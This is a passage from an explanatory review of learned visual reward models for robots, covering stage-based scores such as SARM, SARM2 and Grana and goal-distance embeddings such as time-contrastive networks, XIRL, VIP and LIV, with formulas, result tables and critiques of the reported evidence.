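*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) removes the flags from the robot's practice but keeps stage labels in the training videos. Its method, REDS, gives each subtask a short written description. Code labelled the stage of every frame in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks, and human annotators did so in FurnitureBench, where a real robot assembles furniture. Training moves the embedding of the recent frames, a list of numbers, towards the embedding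 of the matching description and away from the others. During practice, the model selects the description whose embedding points most closely in the same direction as that of the recent frames, as measured by cosine similarity, and computes the reward for that subtask.

The stage number itself serves as the target reward. REDS compares the two with a distance called EPIC, which for rewards of this kind comes down to

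$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the learned reward and the stage number. A learned reward of 10, 10, 20 has a distance of zero from the stage numbers 1, 1, 2, because changing the scale or adding a constant does not change which policy is best. This target is flat within each stage, so a further training term pushes later frames of a demonstration to score higher than earlier ones.

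Kim and colleagues also address a weakness of the 2017 classifiers, which were trained without failed attempts. They train a robot on the first version of the reward, collect its flawed attempts and retrain the reward on them. The software labels these attempts without human help. For each subtask, it uses the lowest similarity in the successful videos as a threshold. When an attempt's similarity drops below the threshold, the software counts the subtask as failed and assigns the rest of the attempt to it. A drawback is that the robot has to practise while the reward is still being learned, as in guided cost learning. Kim and colleagues report that robots trained on REDS learned the Meta-World tasks from fewer trials than with other learned rewards, and did better on some tasks than with hand-written dense rewards.

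Chen, Yu and colleagues object that the reward still rises in steps, with little information inside each stage. They add that matching images to text becomes unreliable when the descriptions are similar. Their own list of steps for folding a T-shirt contains such descriptions, including "Grab near side and fold", "Grab far side and fold" and "Grab bottom and fold".

### SARM and the flattened shirt

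SARM (stage-aware reward modeling) uses human stage labels and a dedicated network that recognises the stage. It also replaces the usual and simplest progress label, a frame's position in its video, which gives frame 50 of 100 a value of 0.5. That label works for short actions that always take about the same time, but flattening a T-shirt may take one pull or a dozen. Chen, Yu and colleagues found that a fully flattened shirt could get any value from 0.2 to 0.8. A network trained on such labels gets contradictory targets for nearly identical pictures, and with squared error the best it can do is predict their average.

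Their remedy starts with a fixed list of subtasks. Annotators watch each video from the overhead camera and record the first and last frame of every subtask. If demonstration $i$ has $T_i$ frames and spends $L_{i,k}$ of them on subtask $k$, the average share of that subtask over all $M$ demonstrations is

$$\bar\alpha_k=\frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{L_{1,k}}{T_1}+\frac{L_{2,k}}{T_2}+\dots+\frac{L_{M,k}}{T_M}\right).$$

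Let $P_{k-1}$ be the sum of the shares of all the earlier subtasks. A frame $t$ in subtask $k$, which runs from frame $s_k$ to frame $e_k$, then gets the label

$$y_t=P_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}.$$

If the first of a task's two subtasks takes up 60% of the time in one demonstration and 80% in another, its average share is 70%.

| Moment | Frame counting, first demonstration | Frame counting, second demonstration | SARM label in both |
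|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through subtask one | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| End of subtask one | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Halfway through subtask two | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| End of subtask two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shorter of two lists for the T-shirt task has five subtasks. On average, grabbing the shirt takes 5% of the time, moving it to the centre 5%, flattening it 25%, folding it 55% and putting it in the corner 10%. A shirt that has just been flattened therefore always gets a progress value of 0.35. The longer list has eight subtasks and comes from a different set of recordings, but its first two shares, 9% and 26%, also add up to 35%.

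Within a subtask, the label still rises with each frame. If someone folds a sleeve, loses the fold and starts again, the label keeps rising. Chen, Yu and colleagues excluded recordings with serious mistakes, so the labels contain no examples of lost progress. Each subtask's share also reflects how long people take to do it rather than how much it matters.

### The two networks and their scores

A single image often doesn't show which stage the robot has reached. As Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of progress rewards, progress also depends on what the robot did earlier and whether it has since undone any of it. SARM therefore takes as input the first frame of the episode and eight frames taken one second apart. It encodes them with CLIP, an existing network trained to match images with captions.

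One network then estimates the probability of each stage. A second network takes the most probable stage as an input and estimates progress within that stage as a number $\hat\tau$ from 0 to 1. The score is $P_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\hat\tau$. A frame 60% of the way through flattening would score $0.10+0.25\times0.6=0.25$. If the first network mistook that frame for folding, the score would be between 0.35 and 0.90.

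The method also takes the robot's joint angles as input, but it is unclear whether they help. The paper's text says they improve accuracy, but its table shows a lower error and a better rollout score without them.

Chen, Yu and colleagues tested the score on T-shirt videos held back from training and on 36 real-robot rollouts, made up of 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures. A rollout counts as a predicted success if its final score is above 0.8 and its average score over the last third is above 0.6. The average score separates the remaining rollouts into partial successes and failures. The rollout score is the number of correct classifications minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 36. The table includes ReWiND, which learns progress from frame order, and GVL, which prompts a vision-language model with shuffled frames, both covered later.

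| Reward model | Mean squared error on demonstrations | Rollout score |
|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.064 | −0.39 |
| REDS | 0.036 | 0.16 |
| ReWiND | 0.019 | 0.50 |
| SARM | 0.009 | 0.94 |

An error of 0.009 means SARM is typically off by about a tenth of the task. If the labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of about 0.083, and GVL is only a little better than that. Random guessing would give a rollout score of about −0.33. SARM classified 35 of the 36 rollouts correctly, and ReWiND classified 27.

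The figure for REDS is doubtful. According to the breakdown in the same table, REDS correctly classified 12 successes, eight partial successes and seven failures. That totals 27, the same as ReWiND, and would give REDS the same rollout score of 0.50.

The demonstration error somewhat favours SARM because SARM's own labelling rule defines the right answer. A rival trained on frame counts is penalised for using different labels as well as for poor predictions. The rollout test doesn't have this problem, and it also reveals errors that don't show up on the demonstrations. SARM's training borrows a technique from ReWiND that adds frames in reverse order to imitate lost progress. Without it, the demonstration error improved slightly, to 0.008, but the rollout score fell from 0.94 to 0.67 because the model no longer detected setbacks.

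On a shorter task, taking dishes out of a rack, SARM's lead was smaller. Its rollout score was 0.67, against 0.55 for ReWiND.

### Copying the parts that make progress

Chen, Yu and colleagues use the score mainly to decide which recorded actions a robot should copy. Plain behaviour cloning gives every recorded action the same weight, including fumbles. Their alternative, reward-aligned behaviour cloning (RA-BC), measures how much the score $\phi$ rises over the next 25 actions,

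$$\hat r_i=\phi(o_i^{t+25})-\phi(o_i^{t}),$$

and turns the result into a weight:

$$w_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat r_i>0.01,\\[2pt] \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\dfrac{\hat r_i-(\mu-2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\right) & \text{if } 0\le\hat r_i\le 0.01,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } \hat r_i<0.\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the rises, and "clip" limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. The training loss is the weighted average of the copying errors.

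Suppose that $\mu$ is 0.006 and $\sigma$ is 0.004. A segment that raises the score by 0.012 gets a weight of 1, and one that raises it by 0.006 gets 0.5. A segment that leaves the score unchanged still gets 0.125, and one that lowers it gets 0.

The threshold of 0.01 corresponds to finishing the whole task in about a minute and a half, the pace of the fastest 5% of demonstrations. Because the labels give each subtask a share of progress proportional to its average duration, someone working at an average pace makes progress at about the same rate in every subtask. RA-BC therefore favours segments that are fast for their own subtask. A filter on total duration would discard a slow recording even if it contained one excellent fold.

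Chen, Yu and colleagues used a two-armed robot and further trained Pi0, a publicly released general-purpose policy, on 200 hours of T-shirt demonstrations. For comparison, they also trained it on the 20 hours of recordings that each lasted less than two minutes. Each entry in the table gives the successes in 12 trials after 40,000 training steps.

| Training | Folding from flat | Folding from crumpled |
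|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, all 200 hours | 1 (8%) | 0 (0%) |
| Plain cloning, 20 hours of fast recordings | 7 (58%) | 0 (0%) |
| RA-BC with ReWiND's score | 6 (50%) | 3 (25%) |
| RA-BC with SARM's score | 10 (83%) | 8 (67%) |

The policy trained with SARM's score succeeded 83% of the time from a flat shirt and 67% from a crumpled one, against 8% and 0% for plain cloning on all the data. But discarding the slow recordings alone gave 58% from a flat shirt. If that policy and SARM's were equally good, a gap as large as 10 successes to 7 would appear more than a third of the time. The result from a crumpled shirt is much stronger, because SARM's policy succeeded eight times and the one trained with the duration filter never did. SARM's lead over ReWiND on that task, eight successes to three, is suggestive but could still be chance.

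RA-BC is a fairly safe use of a learned reward, because the policy never learns by trial and error against it. The reward model only has to rank segments of human demonstrations, which resemble its training data. Chen, Yu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning only on a simulated cube-picking task, starting from a cloned policy that already had a high success rate. They report that SARM's rewards improved the policy further.

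### A shared vocabulary of actions

SARM needs a new list of subtasks, new annotations and a new stage network for every task. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by training the stage network to recognise general actions such as picking up, pouring, sweeping and pressing. They had more than 10,000 hours of annotated robot recordings, in which the same actions recurred across tasks. From 200 hours covering 100 tasks, they chose 21 "action primitives", which account for over 90% of the total task time, and added a null class for everything else. The network learns each class from three hours of examples.

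The network that estimates progress ends in a mixture of experts, which consists of ten small networks (the experts) and eight gates, one for each group of similar primitives. The primitive recognised by the stage network determines which gate is active. When the stage network recognises folding, for example, the gate for shaping clothes chooses the experts. At each moment, the active gate gives every expert a weight and combines the outputs of the two with the highest weights. Removing the stage network raised the mean squared error on demonstrations from 0.020 to 0.034. Keeping the stage network but using a single gate gave an error of 0.026.

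The stage network labeled 85% of frames correctly on average. Its accuracy was 98% for the T-shirt, 71% for setting a dinner table and 58% for putting away an umbrella. The T-shirt figure is less impressive than it looks, because the vocabulary treats flattening and folding as one primitive, so the network did not have to find the boundary between them. SARM's annotators marked that boundary to give a flattened shirt a fixed value.

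SARM2 also returns to labels based on time. Its target for frame $t$ of a recording with $T$ frames is

$$r_t^{*}=-\frac{T-t}{T},$$

which is the frame-counting label minus 1. In the example with two subtasks, the end of subtask one would get −0.4 in one demonstration and −0.2 in the other. Chen, Zheng and colleagues say that this target is easier to adapt to rollouts of varying length, but it brings back the inconsistency that SARM had removed.

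SARM2 reports an error 80% lower than that of the strongest baselines on a set of ten tasks. That figure fits the comparison with two general models, TOPReward (error 0.107) and Robometer (0.093), which had not been trained on those tasks. SARM2 had been, although the test used new recordings. Its error of 0.020 was 44% lower than that of ReWiND (0.036), which was trained on the same ten tasks. Some additional training on the tasks reduced Robometer's error to 0.043, so unequal training accounts for much of the original gap.

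### Practising against the score

SPIRAL, the training procedure that comes with SARM2, starts from a policy cloned from demonstrations and, unlike RA-BC, lets a real robot practise.

1. The cloned policy makes about 100 rollouts. People divide each one into segments, mark every segment as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake, and give the rollout a final progress value. This takes two to three hours per task, and the reward model then trains on the results.
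2. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning on the recorded demonstrations improves the policy, using the original reward model. The cloned policy itself stays fixed, and a small additional network learns corrections to its actions, with a penalty that keeps them small.
3. The improved policy makes 50 to 100 new rollouts, the adapted reward model scores them, and the correction network trains on the scores. This step repeats two or three times without further labelling, although someone still has to reset the scene and watch for danger.

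SPIRAL also trains on a sparse reward for success at the end of an episode, so it does not depend on the progress score alone. The table gives successes on folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard. The methods in the last three rows all start from the policy in the row above them and use three rounds of practice.

| Training | Shorts from flat | Shorts from crumpled | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
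| Plain cloning | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 20 |
| RA-BC with SARM2's score | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning on demonstrations, SARM2's score | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Practice with success signal only | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Practice with adapted Robometer | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| Practice with SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

The reported rise from 58% to 100% is for shorts that start flat, and the rise for the whiteboard is from 50% to 90%. Both starting figures are for a policy already trained with SARM2's rewards, so the increases measure only what practice added. There were again few trials, and a policy that succeeds 80% of the time would complete 12 out of 12 in about 7% of such tests. Still, SARM2 gave the best result on every measure.

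Crumpled shorts remained difficult. Chen, Zheng and colleagues explain that the reward model can't reliably detect whether an attempt has made very crumpled cloth flatter, so the reward barely changes or becomes noisy just when the robot needs guidance.

The labelled rollouts supply information that the demonstrations lack. Under the cloned policy, the robot sometimes held the whiteboard by the lower bar of its stand while cleaning it, which never happened in the demonstrations. The board still got cleaner, but it tilted with each stroke. Annotators marked these segments as adjustments worth no reward, and after practice the robot stopped using that grip.

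### Subtasks described in words

A fixed vocabulary fails when a task needs an action outside it. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, let the user write the subtasks in ordinary language and in the intended order. A vision-language model reads the list, looks at the camera images, picks the subtask that is still unfinished and estimates the progress within it. With $K$ subtasks, $k$ of them complete and local progress $\hat p$, the score is

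$$\hat P=\frac{k+\hat p}{K}.$$

In their experiments, assembling a model airplane has nine subtasks. When six are complete and the seventh, inserting a screw, is half done, the score is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If the robot drops the screw, the score falls to 6/9, or 0.67. Every subtask counts equally, however long it takes, so the end of subtask one in the earlier example would get 0.5 instead of 0.7. The formula assumes that completed subtasks stay completed. If the wing came off while the robot was handling the screw, the credit for attaching it would remain unless the model went back to the earlier subtask.

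The model is also trained on wrong choices of subtask. If it picks a later subtask than the right one, the target for local progress is 0, and if it picks an earlier one, the target is 1. Suppose it chooses subtask eight while the screw is only half inserted, so the correct score is 6.5/9, or 0.72. With a local progress of 0, the score is 7/9, or 0.78. Carrying over the half-finished insertion would raise it to 7.5/9, or 0.83. Choosing a neighbouring subtask therefore changes the score by at most $1/K$ if the local estimate is right.

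Unlike SARM's, the training labels also record setbacks. Annotators mark the subtask boundaries and any stretches in which the robot performed badly or lost progress. The progress curve is then calculated from these marks. It rises 20 times more slowly during poor execution and returns to its value at the start of the subtask when the robot loses progress. In a test with 12 annotators, labeling this way took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 90% of the results without changes. Assigning progress numbers directly took 2.6 minutes, and reviewers accepted 76%. Marking boundaries alone took 1.1 minutes.

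Cao and colleagues trained Grana on 200 mostly short tasks and then adapted it to longer ones. They gave SARM and SARM2 the same annotations and target curves. The table shows the root-mean-square error, measured in subtasks. The airplane task has nine subtasks, so an error of 0.9 would be a tenth of the task.

| Reward model | Airplane, 15 recordings | Airplane, 100 recordings | Toy car, 15 recordings | Toy car, 100 recordings |
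|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 0.75 | 0.49 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| SARM2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Grana | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

Grana was more accurate with 15 annotated recordings than its predecessors were with 100. Its developers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be stronger evidence, but their result confirms that SARM2 needs fewer annotations than SARM.

Choosing the right subtask matters most for reducing error. Before Grana had seen any recordings of the toy car, it chose the right subtask 69% of the time, and its error was 1.38 subtasks. GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, chose correctly 87% of the time. When GPT-6 Astra chose the subtask and Grana estimated only the progress within it, the error fell to 0.49 subtasks.

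The effect on policies is less certain. Cao and colleagues used the adapted scores to weight demonstrations and corrected rollouts, much as RA-BC does. Policies trained with Grana's weights succeeded in 58% of trials on both tasks, compared with 42% for unweighted copying. SARM2's weights gave 33% on the airplane and 42% on the car, no better than unweighted copying. Each figure comes from only 12 trials, so Grana's lead amounts to two or three successes.

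They also used the chosen subtask to monitor a robot. In a tractor assembly task, the software switched to slower, more careful planning when progress stalled or the robot skipped a step, such as reaching for the drill before mounting a wheel. Grana also selected the most promising of the planned actions. The robot completed nine of ten assemblies, compared with two of ten without planning.

### What accurate stages cost

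Sermanet and colleagues wanted a reward that did not require anyone to mark stage boundaries. The *Universal Visual Decomposer* meets that condition, but SARM, SARM2 and Grana all learn from human annotations. Chen, Yu and colleagues annotated 700 T-shirt recordings. If the recordings lasted two minutes on average, marking the boundaries at the speed Cao and colleagues measured would take about 26 hours. Grana's 15 recordings of a three-to-five-minute task would take about an hour and a half, on top of the labels for the 200 tasks in its general training. SARM2 also depends on existing human annotations for other tasks.

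The evidence that labelling stages is necessary is indirect. In the experiments, models with labelled stages track progress better than otherwise similar models without them. But neither SARM nor SARM2 compares its stages with label-free cuts, so how a reward based on such cuts would perform on a T-shirt task is unknown.

General models may reduce the need for annotation. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the written list of ten steps for the toy car, but no annotated recordings. Its error was 0.52 subtasks, slightly lower than SARM's after 100 recordings. Without the list, its error was 1.58, so dividing the task into stages helped even without annotation. On another toy car, with up to 18 steps, its error was 1.81, compared with 0.40 for SARM after 15 recordings. Each score took about 42 seconds to compute, and scoring a single recording of under six minutes cost about $38.

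## Measuring progress as distance to a goal

A score can also be computed without dividing the task into stages. The user supplies a picture of the finished task, a network turns that picture and the robot's current camera image into embeddings, and the score is the negative distance between them. The hard part is training a network whose distances reflect how much of the task remains. Researchers have done this using synchronised cameras, videos of different bodies, and thousands of unrelated human videos.

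### Pixels and lamps

The obvious way to measure the distance between two images is to add up the squared differences between their pixels, which needs no network. Suppose a grey picture of a door has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 255, and the handle covers 50 of them. When the handle turns, it leaves 50 pixels and covers 50 others. If each of these changes by 100, the total is $100\times100^2$, or one million. If a lamp then makes every pixel brighter by 10, that adds $10{,}000\times10^2$, which is also one million, so a barely visible change in the light counts as much as the whole action.

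A differently coloured door, a bag left on the floor or a gripper in place of a hand would change far more pixels than the handle does. A useful embedding has to be insensitive to these changes while still responding to the handle.

### Two cameras, one moment

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, used two phones to teach a network what to ignore. One person poured a drink while filming from their own viewpoint, and another walked around with the second phone. Training uses three frames at a time: an anchor $a$, a frame $p$ that the other phone took at the same instant, and a frame $n$ from a different moment of the same recording. The embedding $f$ should satisfy

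$$\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2+\alpha<\|f(a)-f(n)\|^2,$$

and the loss is the amount by which it fails to. With the margin $\alpha$ of 0.2 that they used, squared distances of 0.5 to the simultaneous frame and 0.4 to the other moment would give a loss of 0.3.

The two simultaneous frames differ in angle, background and blur, so the network can't rely on any of those. Frames from nearby moments look almost the same except for the tilt of the bottle, the position of the hand or the amount of liquid, so the network has to represent these to tell the frames apart.

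The pouring data consisted of 133 recordings of about five seconds each, or 11 minutes in total. In one test, the software took each frame of a new video and looked for its nearest neighbour in another video. The alignment error was the distance between the chosen frame and the correct one, as a share of the length of that part of the video. In the other test, the neighbour had to match the original frame on five facts, such as whether the hand was touching the container.

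| Embedding | Alignment error | Error on the five facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random frame | 28.1% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet features | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Time-contrastive, one camera | 25.8% | 24.3% |
| Time-contrastive, two cameras | 18.8% | 21.4% |

The ImageNet features did about as badly as chance. They came only from the last layer before the classifier, whereas the door-opening reward of 2017 also used middle layers. The two-camera network had an error of 7.8% in recognising whether the hand was touching the container, but 31.5% in recognising whether the receiving glass contained liquid, which was the point of the task. A network trained to detect shuffled frames did slightly better at detecting the liquid, with an error of 28.0%.

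For the reward, Sermanet and colleagues compared the robot with a single video of a person pouring, frame by frame. If $v_t$ is the embedding of frame $t$ of that video and $w_t$ the embedding of the robot's camera image at the same time step, the reward is

$$R=-\alpha\|w_t-v_t\|^2-\beta\sqrt{\gamma+\|w_t-v_t\|^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hand-chosen weights, unrelated to the margin above, and $\gamma$ is a small constant. The squared term dominates when the robot is far from the target, and the square-root term keeps rewarding further improvement when it is close. The goal in this formula moves along with the video, so the robot also has to match the demonstrator's pace.

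A robot arm with seven joints learned to pour orange beads from a video of a person pouring liquid. It began with random movements, whereas the door-opening arm had started from a hand-guided recording. After ten rounds of ten attempts, it consistently poured most of the 189 grams of beads. With a different human video, it needed 20 rounds. Rewards based on ImageNet features or on one-camera training failed. But the arm's controller also received the embedding as an input, so the failures may not be due to the reward alone.

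The training video for this experiment was about an hour long. A third of it showed people pouring, a third showed people doing other things with cups, such as moving them or tipping them over, and a third showed robot arms handling cups. The video therefore included many states that don't appear in successful demonstrations. Sermanet and colleagues trained a new network for each task, and few existing videos come with a synchronised second view.

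### Different bodies, different speeds

Matching a robot to a video frame by frame fails when the robot and the demonstrator do the task differently. To put five pens in a cup, for example, a person may scoop them all up at once, while a two-finger gripper has to move them one at a time. In *XIRL* (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning), Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) used an existing technique, temporal cycle-consistency, to train an embedding that finds the corresponding moments automatically.

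Take two videos of the same task, $A$ and $B$, and pick frame $t$ of $A$. The method finds its match in $B$ as a weighted average over all of $B$'s frames,

$$\tilde v=\sum_k\alpha_k\,\phi(b_k),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{e^{-\|\phi(a_t)-\phi(b_k)\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|\phi(a_t)-\phi(b_j)\|^2}},$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding, so nearby frames get most of the weight. It then goes back from $\tilde v$ to $A$ in the same way. This produces a weight $\beta_k$ for each frame of $A$ and an expected frame number $\mu=\sum_k\beta_k k$. The loss is $(\mu-t)^2$. If the round trip starts at frame 20 and ends at frame 23, the loss is 9.

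The network can't reduce this loss by giving every frame the same embedding, because each round trip would then end near the middle of the video. In a video of 100 frames, the loss for the first frame would be about 2,450. The loss doesn't depend on how fast either video runs, and nobody has to label which body appears in which video.

The goal $g$ is the average embedding of the last frames of all the demonstrations, and the reward for a state is

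$$r(s)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\|\phi(s)-g\|^2.$$

Zakka and colleagues set $\kappa$ to the average distance between the first frames and the goal, which keeps the numbers in a range that suits the learning algorithm.

XIRL's main experiment used a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent pushes three blocks into a zone. Three of the agents are sticks of different lengths, and the fourth is a gripper with two moving fingers. The long stick can sweep up all the blocks at once and needed 48 time steps on average, while the gripper needed 111. Each agent supplied 1,000 demonstrations. In each test, the reward model trained on demonstrations from three agents, and the remaining agent then learned the task from that reward. The agent learned faster with this reward than with rewards from one-camera time-contrastive training or a classifier of final frames. XIRL's reward also worked at least as well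 as the simulator's own reward, which is the share of blocks in the zone.

The demonstrators were policies that Zakka and colleagues had trained with the simulator's reward, so the experiment tests transfer between bodies, not whether XIRL could have replaced that reward from the start. The learning agents received exact positions from the simulator and used images only for the reward. In another test, a simulated robot arm learned from videos of real people how to push an object, but no physical robot learned from XIRL's reward.

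The score responded sensibly to some failures that were absent from its training. In a set of 93 real videos, people used their hands, tongs, tweezers and other tools to move pens into a mug and then into a glass. Leaving the pens in the mug earned about half the final reward of a complete run, and dropping them beside the glass earned little. When a simulated arm bumped into a drawer instead of opening it, the score rose because the arm had approached the drawer. Zakka and colleagues count this as useful partial credit, but a score that measured only how close the arm was to the drawer would also have risen.

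XIRL assumes that every video ends in success. A failed attempt would shift the average that defines the goal. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studies sets of demonstrations that include failures and adds human feedback.

### Steps left to the goal

XIRL needs many videos of the exact task the robot will learn. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) tried to train one embedding, VIP, for tasks that don't appear in its training videos. They trained it on about 72,000 short clips (4.3 million frames) of people doing everyday activities, with no robots.

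VIP treats distance as a value function, the total future reward that a good policy can expect from a given state. Let every step cost 1 until the goal picture is reached. With a discount rate $\gamma$ of 0.98, a state $K$ steps from the goal then has a value of minus

$$d=1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{K-1}=\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}.$$

Ten steps from the goal, $d$ is 9.1, and 50 steps away it is 31.8. VIP has no separate network for this number. It trains the embedding so that the ordinary distance $\|\phi(o)-\phi(g)\|$ between an image $o$ and the goal $g$ equals $d$. Any stretch of video can serve as training data, because its last frame counts as the goal. The loss is

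$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(o_{\text{first}},g)\big]+\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(1+\gamma\,d(o',g)-d(o,g)\big)\big],$$

where $o'$ is the frame after $o$. The first term pulls the start of a clip towards its end. The second grows whenever a frame is less than one step further from the goal than its successor. In balance, the two terms spread the frames out so that each step brings the embedding closer to the goal. In the paper, the final equation has the signs of the two distances inside the exponential reversed, which would reward moving away from the goal, but the pseudocode agrees with the version here.

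The reward for a step is the reduction in distance, $d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g)$. Ma and colleagues tested this reward with their VIP embedding in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks and three camera positions. A planner proposed 32 sequences of 12 actions, tried each one in the simulator and favoured those that ended closest to the goal picture. With VIP, the planner solved about 30% of the tasks, rising to 44% when it could try more sequences. With other embeddings, trying more sequences often lowered the success rate, because the planner found actions that raised the reward without advancing the task.

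Reinforcement learning with VIP's reward reached 40%. The robot solved nothing when it had the same embedding as input but only a success signal as reward. These results come from favourable conditions. Each goal picture was the last frame of a demonstration in the same scene from the same camera, and a real robot can't try out 32 possible futures before each move.

In tests on a real robot arm, VIP's reward weighted the demonstrations, much as SARM's score does in RA-BC. Each recorded action had a weight proportional to $\exp(\tau R)$, where $\tau$ sets how much more weight high-reward actions get. Each task had about 20 demonstrations, except for the drawer task, which had ten demonstrations and 20 failed attempts. The table shows the number of successes in ten trials. R3M is another embedding trained on the same human videos, but also on text descriptions.

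| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, plain cloning | R3M, weighted | R3M, plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 10 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Push a bottle | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Over the four tasks, weighting raised VIP's successes from 13 of 40 to 34 of 40, a clear difference even with so few trials. VIP's success depended mostly on its broad training set of human videos. When Ma and colleagues trained it on only the demonstrations for each task, the robot failed every time.

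### Goals in words

A goal picture can be awkward to produce, since someone has to complete the task once in front of the robot's camera. *LIV* (language-image value learning; Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) ext

ends VIP so that a sentence can replace the picture. Its image network $\phi$ and text network $\psi$ start from the weights of CLIP and produce embeddings in the same space. Its training set was 90,000 captioned clips of people working in kitchens.

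The loss keeps VIP's terms for image goals and adds one that ties the last frame $g$ of a clip to its caption $l$,

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(g),\psi(l))}}{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{\cos(\phi(g_j),\psi(l))}},$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity and the $g_j$ are the last frames of the $B$ clips in the training batch. The term is small when a caption is closer to its own final frame than to those of other clips. VIP's terms arrange the earlier frames of the clip by their distance from that final frame, so the caption indirectly gets the same ordering. CLIP's own training uses only this matching term. After further CLIP training on robot videos, final frames and captions matched almost perfectly, but the scores in between were erratic. The reward is again the change from one frame to the next, this time in similarity to the caption.

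LIV performed poorly in new settings when the goal was given only as a sentence. With a planner similar to VIP's, it completed 1.3% of the tasks in a simulated kitchen and 29.7% in Meta-World. After further training on captioned data from each simulator, the rates rose to 20.0% and 55.2%. The best rival methods reached 16.8% and 47.9%, so LIV's lead in the kitchen was smaller than its reported spread of 4.5 points. The extra data was 250 demonstrations for the kitchen and 50,000 episodes of random movement for Meta-World. The simulator generated captions for the Meta-World episodes from its own tests of success.

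### A necessary step backwards

Distance to the goal works poorly as a measure of progress in tasks where the robot has to move away from the goal before reaching it. Suppose a robot must turn a large knob halfway round, but its wrist can turn only half that far. It has to grip, turn, let go, withdraw, grip again and finish the turn. The goal picture shows the hand on the fully turned knob, so withdrawing the hand takes the robot further from the goal even though the task requires it.

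Suppose the embedding has two numbers, the distance between the hand and the knob and how far the knob still has to turn, with the goal at $(0,0)$. The last column gives the distance VIP's formula would assign if the embedding measured the remaining steps exactly and each move took ten steps.

| Moment | Embedding | Distance to goal | Reward for the move | Distance if exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
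| Start | (3, 4) | 5.00 | | 31.8 |
| Hand grips the knob | (0, 4) | 4.00 | +1.00 | 27.7 |
| Knob half done, wrist at its limit | (0, 2) | 2.00 | +2.00 | 22.7 |
| Hand withdrawn | (2, 2) | 2.83 | −0.83 | 16.6 |
| Hand grips again | (0, 2) | 2.00 | +0.83 | 9.1 |
| Knob fully turned | (0, 0) | 0.00 | +2.00 | 0 |

Withdrawing the hand loses 0.83 of reward, although the robot can't finish without doing so, and gripping again only regains that amount. Withdrawing and gripping again take 20 steps, so a planner that looks 12 steps ahead would keep the hand on the knob, because any plan that starts withdrawing would end further from the goal. XIRL's reward has a similar problem. It scores each state separately, so the robot receives a lower reward at every step while its hand is withdrawn.

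In the table, the wrist at its limit and the fresh grip have the same embedding, but the robot can finish from only one of them. A richer embedding might include the wrist's angle, but it still couldn't distinguish moments that look the same to the camera, such as a pan of soup before and after someone adds salt.

In the last column, the withdrawal counts as progress. Ma and colleagues prove that if VIP's distance equals the true value, it falls at every step of the shortest route, even when that route includes detours. The problem therefore comes from the gap between this ideal distance and what a network learns from the appearance of single frames. Part of that gap can't be closed, because the distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions, while the number of steps a task needs often isn't. For example, knocking over a full glass takes one step, but putting the same water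 back is impossible.

In a related case from LIV's own results, the distance to the goal rose midway through a video of a real robot putting a hat on a bottle. Ma and colleagues found that the robot had lifted the hat higher than necessary and took the rise as a sign that the score detects wasted motion. But if the robot had needed to lift the hat that high to clear an obstacle, the picture of the hat would have moved just as far from the goal. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a robot withdraws to regrasp an object, this kind of distance can wrongly indicate lost progress.

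Rewarding the robot for following a whole video avoids some of these problems. In time-contrastive training, for example, the robot earns reward for withdrawing its hand when the demonstrator does. Intermediate goal images, such as the subgoals of the *Universal Visual Decomposer*, also help.

### When a distance is enough

Goal distance suits short tasks with one recognisable end state and a fairly direct route to it, such as closing a drawer or pushing a bottle to a line. It is also reasonable when the demonstrator and the robot have different bodies, because it scores the scene and needs no record of motor commands. XIRL fits best when there are many videos of different performers completing the task. VIP needs only a goal picture. Time-contrastive training justifies adding a second camera when how the movement is done matters as well as the result.

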